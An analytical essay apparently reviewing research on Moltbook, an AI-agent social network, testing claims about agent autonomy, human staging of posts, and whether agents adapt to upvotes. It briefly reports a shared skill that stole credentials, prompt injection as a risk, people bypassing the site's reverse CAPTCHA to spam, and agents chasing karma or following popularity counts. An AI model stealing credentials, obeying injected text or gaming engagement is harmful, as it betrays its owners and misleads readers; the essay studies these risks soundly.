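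Simon Willison, an independent programmer who writes widely about language models, has another explanation for the strange posts. In *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, he recounts telling The New York Times that most of the content was "complete slop" and that the agents "just play out science fiction scenarios" from their training data. If he is right, a hundred agents can all write about being conscious without influencing each other, because they learned from the same novels. Anyone who wants to show adaptation therefore has to rule out shared training data as the cause.

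Ming Li and colleagues conclude that putting many agents in frequent contact is not enough to make them shape one another. They define socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained contact with other agents, beyond the effects of the agent's own drift and outside events. If it were happening, they would expect posts to converge, agents to respond to feedback, and some agents to gain lasting influence. They found no robust sign of these in Moltbook's early weeks and called the pattern "interaction without influence".

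The two arguments support each other less than they first appear to. People who stage posts can see which ones attract attention and write more of the same. Ning Li himself asks whether human operators performed consciousness because it brought engagement. If they did, a feedback loop would run through the operators even if the agents ignored every vote. Ming Li and colleagues describe Moltbook as having no human users in the loop. If people were prompting many of the accounts, the lack of response to feedback is weaker evidence about how agents behave when left alone.

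Most of these sceptics doubt that the agents acted autonomously, at least in the famous posts, and Ming Li and colleagues reject the claim that the agents adapt. All of them could still accept that agents can cause harm. Willison thinks software like OpenClaw is the technology most likely to produce a "Challenger disaster", named after the space shuttle that exploded in 1986, because of prompt injection, in which an agent reads hostile text and follows it as an instruction. That danger would remain even if every agent on Moltbook ignored its score.

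### Networks that distort whoever posts

Other researchers blame the structure of social networks. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg built a minimal platform where language-model agents could post, repost and follow. They reported that it reproduced familiar problems of human networks, including echo chambers and a small elite with most of the influence. They suggest that these problems arise because reactions to posts and the growth of the network reinforce each other. Changes such as a chronological feed helped only modestly.

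The way votes accumulate can make one post far more popular than another that is equally good. Suppose two equally good posts start with one upvote each, and each later upvote goes to one of them with a probability equal to that post's share of the votes so far. In the long run, the first post's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so half the time one of the two ends up with more than three-quarters of the votes. This result holds whether the voters are people or agents, as long as posts attract votes in proportion to the votes they already have.

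De Marzo and colleagues found some regularities on Moltbook that resemble those of human communities, such as the way attention to a post fades with age. Alexander, after reading the site, put the idea more bluntly in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*. He wrote that any intelligence with a social network will end up producing "optimizationslop", such as posts that analyse what the top ten posts have in common. An agent that writes such a post has looked at which posts did well, but that isn't evidence that it wrote differently afterwards.

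This view has two problems. The first is that language models learned from human text, much of it from social media, so a network of agents may look like a human one because the agents imitate people. Larooij and Törnberg's result would then be weaker evidence about structure than it seems. The second is that unequal attention isn't harmful in itself. If one of two equally accurate posts gets nearly all the votes, that is unfair to the other post's author but misleads nobody. Amplification becomes harmful only if the network also favours worse posts or something keeps supplying them.

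Ming Li and colleagues also found that no agents on Moltbook stayed influential for long. That is more consistent with individual posts becoming popular by chance than with a lasting elite of agents.

Supporters of this view can accept everything the sceptics say about autonomy and adaptation. Agents whose writing never changes could still produce a distorted feed if the site promoted their worst posts. On this view, redesigning the site would help more than improving the models.

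### Communities worth developing

The optimists think that agents can be useful to each other and to their owners. According to SmarterX, Schlicht has acted on that belief by letting his own agent run much of Moltbook, and he says the agent also powers the site's code. Meta has expressed similar hopes for its purchase of Moltbook. Schlicht and Meta both have a commercial interest in agents being useful, so their optimism is weak evidence. Before the purchase, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said he did not find Moltbook "particularly interesting".

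Willison found "genuinely useful information" there as well as slop. One agent explained how it had learned to control its owner's Android phone over the internet, and linked to a setup guide that Willison thought really useful. He had mentioned both the slop and the useful posts in his first article, so his later comment to the Times was not a change of mind.

Chen and colleagues give the fullest version of the optimistic case. They compare Moltbook to the "learning webs" that Ivan Illich described in *Deschooling Society*, in which people who want to learn find people who can teach them without going through a school. They say agents pick up skills in their daily work, share them as files that others can install, and discuss them on the forum. Votes can reward posts that protect readers. One early post warning that a shared weather skill was stealing passwords and other credentials received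 4,936 upvotes.

The researchers also report that agents enforced norms through social pressure. Some mocked bland, inauthentic posters as "LinkedIn Molty". A post with 728 upvotes complained that Moltbook rewards reaction over truth, which is close to El and Zou's argument. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether the criticized agents then changed how they wrote, so these examples show disapproval but don't establish that it enforced any norms.

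Less encouragingly, the researchers found that agents made statements far more often than they asked questions, and that most comments were separate responses to a post rather than parts of a conversation. The researchers say they cannot measure whether agents learn from the community. They open the paper by suggesting that the singularity is already under way in small steps, which goes well beyond their data.

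Adaptation matters as much to the optimists as it does to El and Zou. If agents ignore each other's posts, a useful discovery stays with the agent that made it. One improvement that Chen and colleagues propose is a karma bonus for thoughtful replies, which can directly influence only agents that respond to karma. The optimists disagree with El and Zou about what engagement would reward.

### Which disagreements are real

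The table sets out what each view implies about the five claims.

| View | Autonomy | Adaptation | Distortion | Amplification | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition corrupts | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Agents ignore each other; people stage posts | No, for the famous posts | No | Left open | Left open | Possible, mainly through insecure software |
| Networks distort | Not needed | Not needed | Some | Yes | Yes |
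| Communities are useful | Yes | Yes | Avoidable | Can help good posts | Smaller than the benefits |

Some of these views can be true at different times. Agents may have ignored feedback in February 2026 but could start responding to it later. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that adapt while in use to have a competitive advantage, which would give developers a reason to build them.

Better memory could bring this about, but the evidence for that is indirect. Ming Li and colleagues attribute Moltbook's lack of stable structure and consensus to the absence of a shared social memory, though they count the agents as already having memories of their own. Giving each agent a larger private memory might therefore change little, unless the agents used it to record how their posts did or had a common record to consult.

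In *Import AI 443*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) describes sites like Moltbook as a giant shared scratchpad, and asks how agents might use it to influence newcomers that arrive with no history. He also asks what would happen if someone filtered the site for rich discussions or solved problems and used them to train future systems through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Models trained this way could then join Moltbook.

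Any prediction can be defended by saying that the effect hasn't appeared yet, so this defence needs conditions under which it would fail. A fair test would use agents that can see their scores, keep notes about them and post for months. If those agents still wrote the same way whatever votes they got, that would be strong evidence against the idea that agents adapt to votes through their context, though not against selection by owners or later training.

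The optimists' disagreement with Ming Li and colleagues is harder to resolve. The same agents cannot both learn from each other's posts and remain unaffected by them in the same weeks. But a study of whole posts could miss small effects. For example, an agent might install a safer weather skill after reading a warning but keep writing exactly as before.

Researchers have to establish who was directing the agents before they can attribute a change in posts to the agents themselves. If an owner dictated the posts that drifted towards whatever was popular, it was the owner who adapted.

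## How much of the posting is directed by people

People can direct a Moltbook post by writing it themselves and submitting it under an agent's name, telling an agent what to post, or running a script that publishes their text on a timer. A post is undirected if no person chose or requested it. An owner's standing instructions count as configuration rather than direction, because they can strongly influence what an agent writes without anyone deciding on a particular post.

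Moltbook publishes the text and time of each post but not what prompted it. The Network Contagion Research Institute looked at about 47,000 posts from the first three days and judged it "fundamentally ambiguous" which ones people had written. Ning Li, who quotes that judgment, tried to identify them by looking at when agents post.

### Regular and irregular gaps

An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals set by its heartbeat, while requests from its owner can come at any time and make the intervals less even. Li measures this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap. Because the coefficient is a ratio, an agent that posts every hour and one that posts every six hours can both score close to zero.

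Two hypothetical agents each write five posts in 16 hours. One posts on a timer, with gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours. The mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.71 hours, so the coefficient of variation is 0.18. The other agent's owner asks for several posts in one evening and then goes to bed, which gives gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 5.8 hours and the coefficient is 1.44.

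Li counts accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. He left out comments, because agents often write them in response to somebody else, and classified only accounts with at least five posts.

| Coefficient | Li's reading | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous, very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Autonomous, regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
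| 1.0 to 2.0 | Human-influenced, irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human-influenced, very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

In total, 15.3% of the accounts in the table look autonomous and 54.8% look human-influenced. The table covers only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts that wrote something in Moltbook's first fourteen days, because the other 82% posted too rarely to classify.

The autonomous accounts' share of posts was probably higher than their share of accounts, because they posted more often. Their median was 11.3 posts a day, compared with 5.0 for the human-influenced accounts. If those medians were means, the autonomous accounts would have written about 39% of the two groups' combined posts.

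The results also depend heavily on how Li counted. His first version, dated five days earlier, classified 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. He attributes the change to the longer observation period and the exclusion of comments.

### Errors in both directions

A script that posts an owner's advertisements every four hours scores close to zero, so Li's rule counts it as autonomous even though a person wrote every word. This may have happened in his data. One group of 156 posts about "CLAW Mint" had a high autonomous share (64%), and Li's keyword list treats $CLAW as a cryptocurrency token.

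It is at least as easy to mistake an autonomous agent for one prompted by a person. Suppose an agent posts every half hour on a laptop that is on eight hours a day. Each day has 15 gaps of half an hour and one of 16.5 hours, which gives a coefficient of variation of 2.58. Li considers anything above 2 strongly suggestive of human prompting, but nobody prompted this agent. An owner who uses OpenClaw's setting to limit the heartbeat to certain hours would produce the same pattern.

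Changing the interval has a similar effect. An agent with 30 half-hour gaps followed by 10 six-hour gaps scores 1.27, even if both schedules ran perfectly. The thirteen agents that Wilson and colleagues ran on Moltbook had interruptions and changes like these. The researchers sometimes restarted stalled sessions by hand, occasionally at a different frequency, but did not choose what the agents posted.

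An agent that visits on a perfectly regular schedule may still fail the test if it doesn't post on every visit. If it posts on a random share *p* of its visits, the coefficient is the square root of 1 − *p*. An agent that posts on half of them scores 0.71 and counts as unclear. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits, which is a lot for an agent told to post only when it has something to say.

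Moltbook's limits on how often an account may post can also make an agent's posting times irregular. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, some sessions published nothing because the agent had reached a limit. Irregular timing therefore doesn't prove that a person was involved.

*Form Without Function* offers some support. It examined the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of its crawl and rated 99 of them irregular, with a coefficient of 0.7 or more. Yet their median gaps were under four minutes, and many were under one minute, which is far too fast for a person to keep up. The gaps are between actions of any kind, including comments, so this isn't a direct test of Li's rule, but it does show that software can produce very uneven timing.

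*Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets that borrows Li's approach, draws a narrower conclusion from the same measure. It calls regular timing "automation-consistent behavior", a term that leaves open who chose the words.

There is also some doubt about which rhythm to look for. Li expects visits every four hours or more, as Moltbook's instructions suggest, while *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) uses OpenClaw's default of 30 minutes. An agent that visited every four hours and posted once per visit would write at most six posts a day. The typical autonomous account in Li's data wrote almost twice that many, so many of these accounts must have been on a different schedule.

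### The February outage

Li had no accounts known to be prompted or unprompted, so he could not check his classifications directly. His main evidence for them comes from an outage. Moltbook went offline on January 31, after Wiz found its database exposed, and when it came back on February 3 every agent needed new login details. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. He concludes that agents with attentive owners came back first.

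This evidence is weaker than it looks. Both percentages also appear in the first version of the study, and Li did not update them when he changed the classification. Elsewhere in the current version, he reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart, which he attributes to agents on a heartbeat resuming before their owners got involved. That conflicts with his other explanation, that autonomous agents had to wait for their owners to log them in again, yet he treats both as support for his method.

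The outage may also have distorted the classification. If an agent posted exactly every four hours for eight days, except for one gap of 44 hours (the length Li gives for the outage), its coefficient would be 1.17 and the rule would classify it as human-influenced. The start and end times Li gives are almost 68 hours apart, which would make the effect larger. He describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the outage. Accounts that started posting only after the restart would not be affected.

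Li also checked the timing measure against owner type and content. In the first version of the paper, 28.5% of the most irregular accounts had an owner with no followers on X, compared with 18.3% of the most regular, and irregular accounts had more promotional content. In the current version, neither owner type nor content is significantly associated with timing. Li suggests that these measures capture different aspects of human involvement. That is plausible, since an owner can advertise on a schedule, but it leaves the timing measure with little independent support.

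### Where the famous posts came from

Li also traced six themes that made Moltbook famous. For each, he searched for keywords, found the earliest post that contained them and looked up the timing of its author's posts. He then compared how common the theme was before and after the outage.

Li attributes four of the six themes to people. The earliest posts about consciousness, cryptocurrency and Crustafarianism, a joke religion about lobsters, came from accounts with irregular timing. The account that posted the earliest manifesto against humans scored 0.88 for timing, in the unclear range, but Li attributes that theme to people because its share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after the outage. The evidence on claims about a secret language was mixed.

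The remaining theme was agents' habit of writing about "my human". Li traced it to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. This is a different kind of direction because the company suggests a topic to every agent at once.

The drop after the outage is poor evidence of human prompting. Posts about "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li doesn't attribute those to owners. In the first version, Li attributed themes to people based only on timing, and he added the rule about falling popularity later.

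Li's most quoted finding, that no famous theme started with a clearly autonomous account, is also weaker evidence than it seems. He could classify only four of the six original authors by their timing. If 84.7% of accounts are not autonomous, four accounts picked at random would all fall outside the autonomous group about 51% of the time (0.847⁴), so the result would be unsurprising even if timing had nothing to do with who started a theme. Li's reading of the posts themselves adds little. For example, he considers the sophistication of an early post on error correction in quantum computing and neuroscience a sign of careful human writing, but a current language model can easily write such a post.

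People may well have staged most of the famous posts. The timing data just can't establish it.

### People posing as agents

People could post as agents. Moltbook accepts posts from any program that has an agent's access key, so a person with the key can send text without using a model. A reporter for Wired joined the site and posted as an agent. The news site 404 Media found that, before the outage, people could also use the exposed database to post under any agent's name.

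Wiz's average of 88 agents per owner, based on about 17,000 owners and 1.5 million registrations, is a poor guide to how many posting agents each owner has. Li notes that the site did not limit registrations, so anyone could have raised the average further by registering agents in a simple loop. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for detecting coordinated agents, links 2,328 agents to Schlicht's X account, which the researchers attribute to maintenance and testing, and no more than four to any other. The first version of Li's study found 18,651 owner accounts in a dataset of 22,020 agents that had written something, or about 1.2 agents per owner. One person can control several X accounts, and 31% of the owner accounts had no followers, so some were probably disposable. Still, neither count suggests that owners typically ran large numbers of active agents.

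Schlicht's account is also linked to at least eight of the agents whose posts drew the most comments in MoltGraph. One of them, eudaemon_0, averaged more than 1,000 comments per post across three posts. The link alone doesn't show that he chose what they posted.

The arithmetic puzzle that Moltbook introduced in February 2026 is a reverse CAPTCHA, meant to keep people out by being easy for a program and hard for a person. According to the checklist that Wilson and colleagues gave their agents, the agent has to ignore stray symbols in the text, find the two numbers and the operation, and send back the answer to two decimal places within five minutes. For example, the puzzle might describe a lobster that swims at 20 metres a minute and slows down by 5, and the agent would answer 15.00. Moltbook suspends an account that fails ten times.

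A person can paste the puzzle into a chatbot and copy the answer well within five minutes, or write a script that does this automatically. Passing the test shows only that a person or program with access to a language model handled the submission. The test also doesn't stop owners from dictating posts, because their agents are real and solve the puzzle themselves. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got around Moltbook's verification to post large amounts of spam.

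The site also allows each person only one agent and enforces this through the linked X account. That makes it harder to run many agents, but a person with one agent can still write all of its posts.

### Instructions written in advance

Owners who never ask for a post can still influence everything their agent writes by configuring it. Wilson and colleagues tried to measure how much each part of the configuration matters. One of their thirteen agents had OpenClaw's default settings. Four others each had a different personality file (SOUL.md), four had different operating rules on autonomy and memory, and four ran on different models. All but the last four ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

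The table gives the lowest and highest result in each group. "Questions" is the number of question marks per 100 sentences, and "objections" is the number of phrases such as "I disagree" or "however" per 100 sentences.

| What varied | Words per post or comment | Questions | Objections | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality file | 9–261 | 0–23.4 | 3.2–32.7 | 4–9 |
| Model | 96–216 | 0–2.6 | 13.6–20.2 | 1–6 |
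| Operating rules | 66–93 | 5.0–18.6 | 4.8–7.0 | 4–11 |
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |

The personality file had the largest effect on how agents wrote, while the operating rules made the most difference to how many communities they wrote in. With the same files, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote more than twice as much per post or comment as GPT 5.4. Wilson and colleagues conclude that no single part of the configuration dominates on every measure.

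Some of these results show only that agents follow instructions. Of the four agents with their own personality files, the one that asked no questions was instructed in its file not to ask any, and the one that objected most had a file describing disagreement as good. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since each setting had only one agent. The prompts that started each session varied too. For example, the agents with different personalities were told to engage according to SOUL.md, while those on different models were told only to engage with the platform.

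*When Agents Talk* concludes from the files that an owner determines what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up, which makes it a "programmable persona". That fits an agent with a detailed file, but is too strong as a general claim. Nine of Wilson's thirteen agents used OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, which encourages an agent to have opinions but doesn't supply any. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that the configuration files don't have to specify which content an agent prefers, either. With the default files, an agent's topics must come mainly from its model and from what it reads on the site, which also leaves it more room to respond to votes.

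### How much is undirected

Taken at face value, Li's figures mean that between 15% and 45% of the accounts he could classify were undirected, depending on how many of the unclear ones had owners who prompted them. His rule can wrongly count at most 15% of accounts as autonomous, because only that many passed the test, but it can wrongly count up to 55% as human-influenced. Ordinary events, such as a laptop going to sleep, would cause the second error. The true undirected share could therefore easily be above 45%, so the claim that people directed most of Moltbook's accounts is unproven, even for February.

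At least a few agents seem to have acted without anyone dictating their posts. In *Autoreflection*, a philosophical study of agents on Moltbook, Lewis (2026) describes three from the platform's first twelve days and argues that their machine signatures rule out human puppeteering.

The evidence for later months is thinner. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, found that 30,076 of the 181,585 agents active between late January and mid-June ran on a regular schedule and wrote at least ten posts or comments. That is 17%, which can't be compared with Li's 15% because the criteria are different. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found an account that published 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes. No owner could have requested those one at a time, though a script could have posted them. The researchers did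 not check whether all the accounts they studied were really agents.

Many owners probably guide what their agents post without dictating it. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners, all of whom had given their agents guidance or source material. Owners of agents with more varied posts also tended to revise that material when the posts became repetitive. An agent can therefore write every post unprompted while its owner keeps changing the material it uses. All 11 owners were men, most worked in technology, and the researchers had recruited them partly because their agents were unusual, so other owners may behave differently.

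Better records could settle much of this. For each post, a log could record whether a heartbeat, a mention or a message from the owner triggered it. The log could also store a digital fingerprint of the instruction files, which would reveal any change without making the text public. Those files are on owners' machines, where researchers can't read them.

A digital signature on each entry would reveal later tampering, but it would not guarantee that the entry was true, because the owner controls the computer that writes it. The company that runs the model could provide a stronger check, since it receives the whole prompt, including any request from the owner. It could certify what kind of prompt led to a post without publishing the prompt. This would not work for models that owners run on their own computers, and owners may not want a company to inspect prompts that can include their email.

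Asking owners to label their posts as requested, scheduled or undirected would be much easier, but anyone staging a post has a reason to lie. For research, accurate logs from 200 randomly chosen accounts would be enough to estimate the undirected share to within about seven percentage points, and would also show how often Li's rule is right. A random sample would be hard to get, though. Lai and colleagues could identify the owners of only 2,525 regularly active agents, and obtained 11 interviews and 53 survey responses.

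## Whether agents change what they write when it is upvoted

Two studies of Moltbook's first weeks examined whether upvotes change what agents write and reached opposite conclusions. Ming Li, Xirui Li and Zhou found that agents' later posts did not become more similar to their successful ones. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported in *MoltNet* that agents respond strongly to social rewards and drift away from their stated personas after a popular post.

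The first study, which used the better test, suggests that agents that posted often did not noticeably adjust what they wrote in response to their scores in the site's first twelve days. This does not rule out small effects, effects on agents that post less, or changes since February. In simulations, language models follow visible counts when they choose what to recommend, and saved memories can change their behaviour a lot. Handing out upvotes at random and seeing what the agents write next would settle the question, but nobody appears to have run that experiment.

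### The shuffled-score test

Ming Li and colleagues put each agent's posts in chronological order and split them into blocks of ten. In each block, they picked the three posts with the highest scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and the three with the lowest. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts were more like the high-scoring posts or the low-scoring ones.

To compare posts, they used a small language model that turns each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. Averaging the lists gives a centre for a group of posts. The distance *d* between two centres is 1 minus their cosine similarity, which makes it 0 when they point in the same direction. The test then takes three steps:

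- change in distance from the winners: Δ_top = *d*(next, top) − *d*(current, top)
- change in distance from the losers: Δ_bottom = *d*(next, bottom) − *d*(current, bottom)
- net progress = Δ_bottom − Δ_top

Suppose the current block is 0.30 from both the winners and the losers, and the next block is 0.28 from the winners and 0.36 from the losers. Then Δ_top is −0.02, Δ_bottom is 0.06 and net progress is 0.08. Positive net progress means the agent moved towards what scored well.

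The subtraction matters because the current block contains the winning posts and the next block does not, so the next block will usually be further from the winners even if the agent has changed nothing. The same is true of the losers, and subtracting one from the other removes most of this effect.

For a baseline, the researchers shuffled the ten scores within each block and calculated net progress again. Shuffling breaks any link between a post's content and its score but leaves the posts in the same order. If agents were learning from their scores, net progress should be higher with the real scores than with the shuffled ones. Instead, both sets of results centred near zero and almost completely overlapped. The researchers found the same when they compared short word sequences, which would pick up some changes in style, instead of meanings.

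This is good evidence against a large effect, but it is hard to say how small an effect the test could have detected. The researchers judged the result from the overlap of two distributions and gave no average difference or margin of error. If only one agent in twenty changed its writing in response to its scores, the distributions would look much the same. In the copying model described earlier, one response in twenty was enough to take a style from 5% to 50% of all posts in 12 days.

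The test also covers only frequent posters, because an agent needs at least 20 posts to fill two blocks. The data contain 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents, an average of about 7.5 each, so at most 37% of agents can have reached 20. In a separate comparison of the first and second halves of each agent's posts, the most active agents changed least. This is partly because an average over many posts varies less, but the agents in the test may also have been less likely than others to change what they write.

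The null result may also be due to scarce votes. In the larger set of posts in *Form Without Function*, more than half had no upvotes. If zeros were that common here and randomly distributed, nearly 90% of blocks would contain at least four posts with no votes, so the choice of which three counted as losers would be arbitrary. A winner might also beat a loser by only one or two votes, which would give agents little to learn from.

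But votes were probably less scarce in the data that Ming Li and colleagues used. Their data end on February 8, when agents were still engaging with each other's posts a good deal, and 81% of the posts had at least one comment. In MoltNet's data, which run to the end of February, only about 34% did. The scarcity of votes may have weakened the test, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

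A simpler explanation is that many agents never looked at their scores. The checklist that Wilson and colleagues gave their agents, for example, had no step for checking them. If most owners used similar checklists, the null result is weak evidence of how agents would respond to scores they did see.

Agents write about karma. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorted early posts into 150 topics and labelled one of them "Agents Observing Sentience to Seek Karma Reinforcement". But an agent can discuss karma without changing its posts to earn more.

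### Influence between agents

In a second test, Ming Li and colleagues looked at whether agents' posts became more like the posts they commented on. For each comment, they checked whether the agent's 20 posts before it or its 20 posts after it were closer in meaning to the post it had commented on. To allow for subjects that everyone was discussing, they did the same with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. Agents' posts did not move closer to the posts they had commented on, and the results largely overlapped with those for the random posts.

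This test would detect only a strong effect. Agents that commented wrote about 100 comments each on average, so a single comment would have to measurably affect the next 20 posts while the agent was commenting on dozens of other things. The test also counts comments rather than agents, and three accounts wrote a quarter of all the comments in the data. If those accounts posted often enough to qualify, a few spam programs could outweigh thousands of ordinary agents.

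The comment test can't detect agents that copy popular posts without commenting on them. If many agents did that, posts across the site should have become more alike. The researchers compared each post with the ten most similar posts from the same day. This similarity rose for about three days after launch and then levelled off, while the average similarity between all posts stayed low. That rules out one subject quickly coming to dominate the site, though a slower change would have been hard to see in twelve days. A shared habit, such as a dramatic opening line, could also spread without making the posts' subjects more alike.

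The researchers also posted 45 questions on the site asking agents which posts and accounts were worth knowing. Fifteen received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. Few agents seem to have known what was successful there, although most of the questions got no response.

There is more evidence that agents influence each other within a single thread. Feng and colleagues had a language model label hostile posts and comments. Comments were hostile 13.7% of the time under hostile posts, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Replies to an early hostile comment were hostile 25.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% otherwise. A divisive subject could produce both the first hostile comment and the later ones, so these figures don't prove that hostility spread from one agent to another. An agent usually has the thread in its context when it replies, but it may not when it writes its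 next post. Agents could therefore influence each other's replies without changing each other's posts.

### Posts written after the biggest success

MoltNet combines ten public collections of Moltbook data and covers 148,335 agents and just over a million posts from January 27 to February 28. Feng and colleagues found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of its posts came afterwards. The share fell steadily with karma, from about 60% among agents with the highest karma to about 35% among agents with a karma of 5. They concluded that upvotes lead agents, especially popular ones, to post more.

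Chance could produce most of this pattern. Suppose an agent has written *n* posts, and any of them is equally likely to be its most upvoted one. On average, (*n* − 1)/2 posts come after it, which is a share of

(*n* − 1) / 2*n*.

That share is 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten, and 49.5% for one with a hundred. Karma adds up over posts, so agents with little karma tend to have few posts, and their share would be low even if no agent looked at votes.

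Only the part above 50% needs another explanation, and fading attention is an obvious candidate. Chen and colleagues found that comments per post fell steeply in the site's first three weeks. If votes fell too, agents that joined early probably wrote their most upvoted post early and most of their other posts later. If a post from the first half of an agent's history is twice as likely to be its most upvoted as one from the second half, the expected share is about 58%, very close to the share Feng and colleagues found.

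The measure could miss real learning. If an agent got better at earning upvotes, its most upvoted post would come late and few posts would follow it, so the measure could show no response to votes even for the agent that had learned the most.

### Drift away from the profile

Feng and colleagues again used embeddings to compare each agent's profile description with its posts before and after its most upvoted one. The sample was 9,214 agents that had a description of at least 50 characters, at least three posts and at least one post with a positive score. The mean similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71.0% of the agents moved away from their descriptions. Agents with higher-scoring posts were more likely to have done so.

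This analysis has no comparison group, so the fall could have other causes, such as the passage of time. Among agents active for at least a week, the running average of similarity to the profile fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. If those agents wrote the same amount each day, their writing on days two to seven was about 8% less similar to the profile than their writing on day one. This could be simply because new agents introduce themselves, and introductions resemble profiles.

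A drop of 8% in a week is smaller than the 26% drop around the most upvoted post, so time may not explain all of it. But the drop could also come from near-identical token-trading posts, which make up 57.2% of MoltNet's posts and mostly appeared on February 9. These posts contain a line of trading code and have little to do with any agent's profile. If their similarity to a typical profile were 0.1, they would cause the whole drop by making up only about 36% of the later posts. Feng and colleagues don't mention removing them for this test.

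It is also doubtful that agents were following their profiles to begin with. Feng and colleagues compared posts and comments with the profiles of random agents and set a threshold at the similarity that only 5% of these random pairs exceeded. Only 5.83% of posts exceeded the threshold when compared with their own author's profile, so by this measure a post matched its author's profile hardly better than a random agent's. Both averages in the drift result, 0.345 and 0.256, are also below the random pairs' median of 0.4907, and the researchers don't explain why.

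Even if agents really did drift away from their profiles, that would not show that they were adapting to votes. An agent whose profile says it loves gardening might start writing about the news because the news changed. Another might learn that gloomy posts win votes and write gloomy posts about gardening, which would keep it close to its profile. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have to compare the later posts with the popular post itself, as Ming Li and colleagues did.

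The two results don't contradict each other as directly as their conclusions suggest:

| | Ming Li and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Last day of data | February 8 | February 28 |
| Posts in the data | 290,251 | 1,044,201 |
| Later posts compared with | The agent's own high- and low-scoring posts | The agent's profile |
| Baseline | The same posts with shuffled scores | None |
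| Result | No systematic movement | Similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256 |

A simple check would be to repeat the MoltNet calculation around a randomly chosen post from each agent, with the token posts removed. If similarity falls just as much, upvotes did not cause the drop. Researchers could also run the shuffled-score test on the eight months of posts that De Marzo and colleagues collected, using only blocks in which the winners had far more votes than the losers.

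A null result from that larger test would be fairly convincing, but a positive one would still be ambiguous. If interest in a subject is growing, posts about it will score well and agents will write more of them, whether or not they see the scores.

### Models that follow visible counts

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers control what each model sees. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one. It adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unknown songs, sometimes seeing how often others had downloaded each one.

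In the new version, 168,480 agents running on 13 models took turns recommending songs. Each agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of them to recommend. Some agents saw no information about earlier choices. Others saw how many recommendations each song already had, with the titles either in random order or sorted by popularity. For every model, the researchers ran eight separate populations in each of the two conditions that showed counts.

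All 13 models followed the counts. On average, seeing the counts changed their recommendations about nine times as much as it had changed people's choices in Music Lab when the songs were in random order, and four times as much when the most popular songs came first. Which songs became popular depended heavily on luck. For every model, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the songs' later popularity better than their appeal to agents that saw no counts did.

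People also corrected their early mistakes more reliably than the models did. In 15 of the 16 human populations, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in the second half of the experiment. Among the models, it sometimes moved closer and sometimes further away, and the average change was about zero when titles were sorted by popularity. The human comparison is rough, because people listened to songs and downloaded them while the models read lyrics. It would also have been unsurprising if popularity had departed less from independent appeal among the models, since reading 48 titles takes them almost no effort.

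Stronger models followed the crowd less. When titles were sorted by popularity, GPT-5 departed about as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, departed more than eight times as far as people. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to be less susceptible on simple tasks like this one. But owners often have a reason to run heartbeats on a cheap model, so agents on Moltbook may be more susceptible than the best models available.

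These agents chose songs and wrote nothing, so the experiment shows that visible counts can influence votes, but not that they would influence an agent's next post. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. It simulated the Chinese network Weibo with 558 agents, which were far more likely to like or share posts that were already popular. However, the researchers did not randomise popularity, so the popular posts may have been more appealing to begin with.

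Peng and colleagues varied what agents were told about others. When the prompt described liking as the usual response, agents liked posts in 14.5% to 24.8% of their actions, compared with 4.1% to 9.5% when they were told nothing about what was usual. A remark in a prompt about what others do can therefore change an agent's behaviour considerably. An agent's own note that "most top posts are confessions" is also a remark about what others do.

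### Agreeing with a majority

Other experiments test whether a model gives up a correct answer when several others give a wrong one, as the psychologist Solomon Asch did with people in the 1950s. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents conformed far more on questions they could not answer than on ones they could. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conformed more on harder tasks and that larger models conformed less, at least when the models reasoned before answering.

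If uncertainty makes models conform, posts might be especially open to influence, because there is no correct thing to post. But in these experiments models faced direct pressure on a single answer, while an agent choosing a subject for a post faces no majority and can choose anything.

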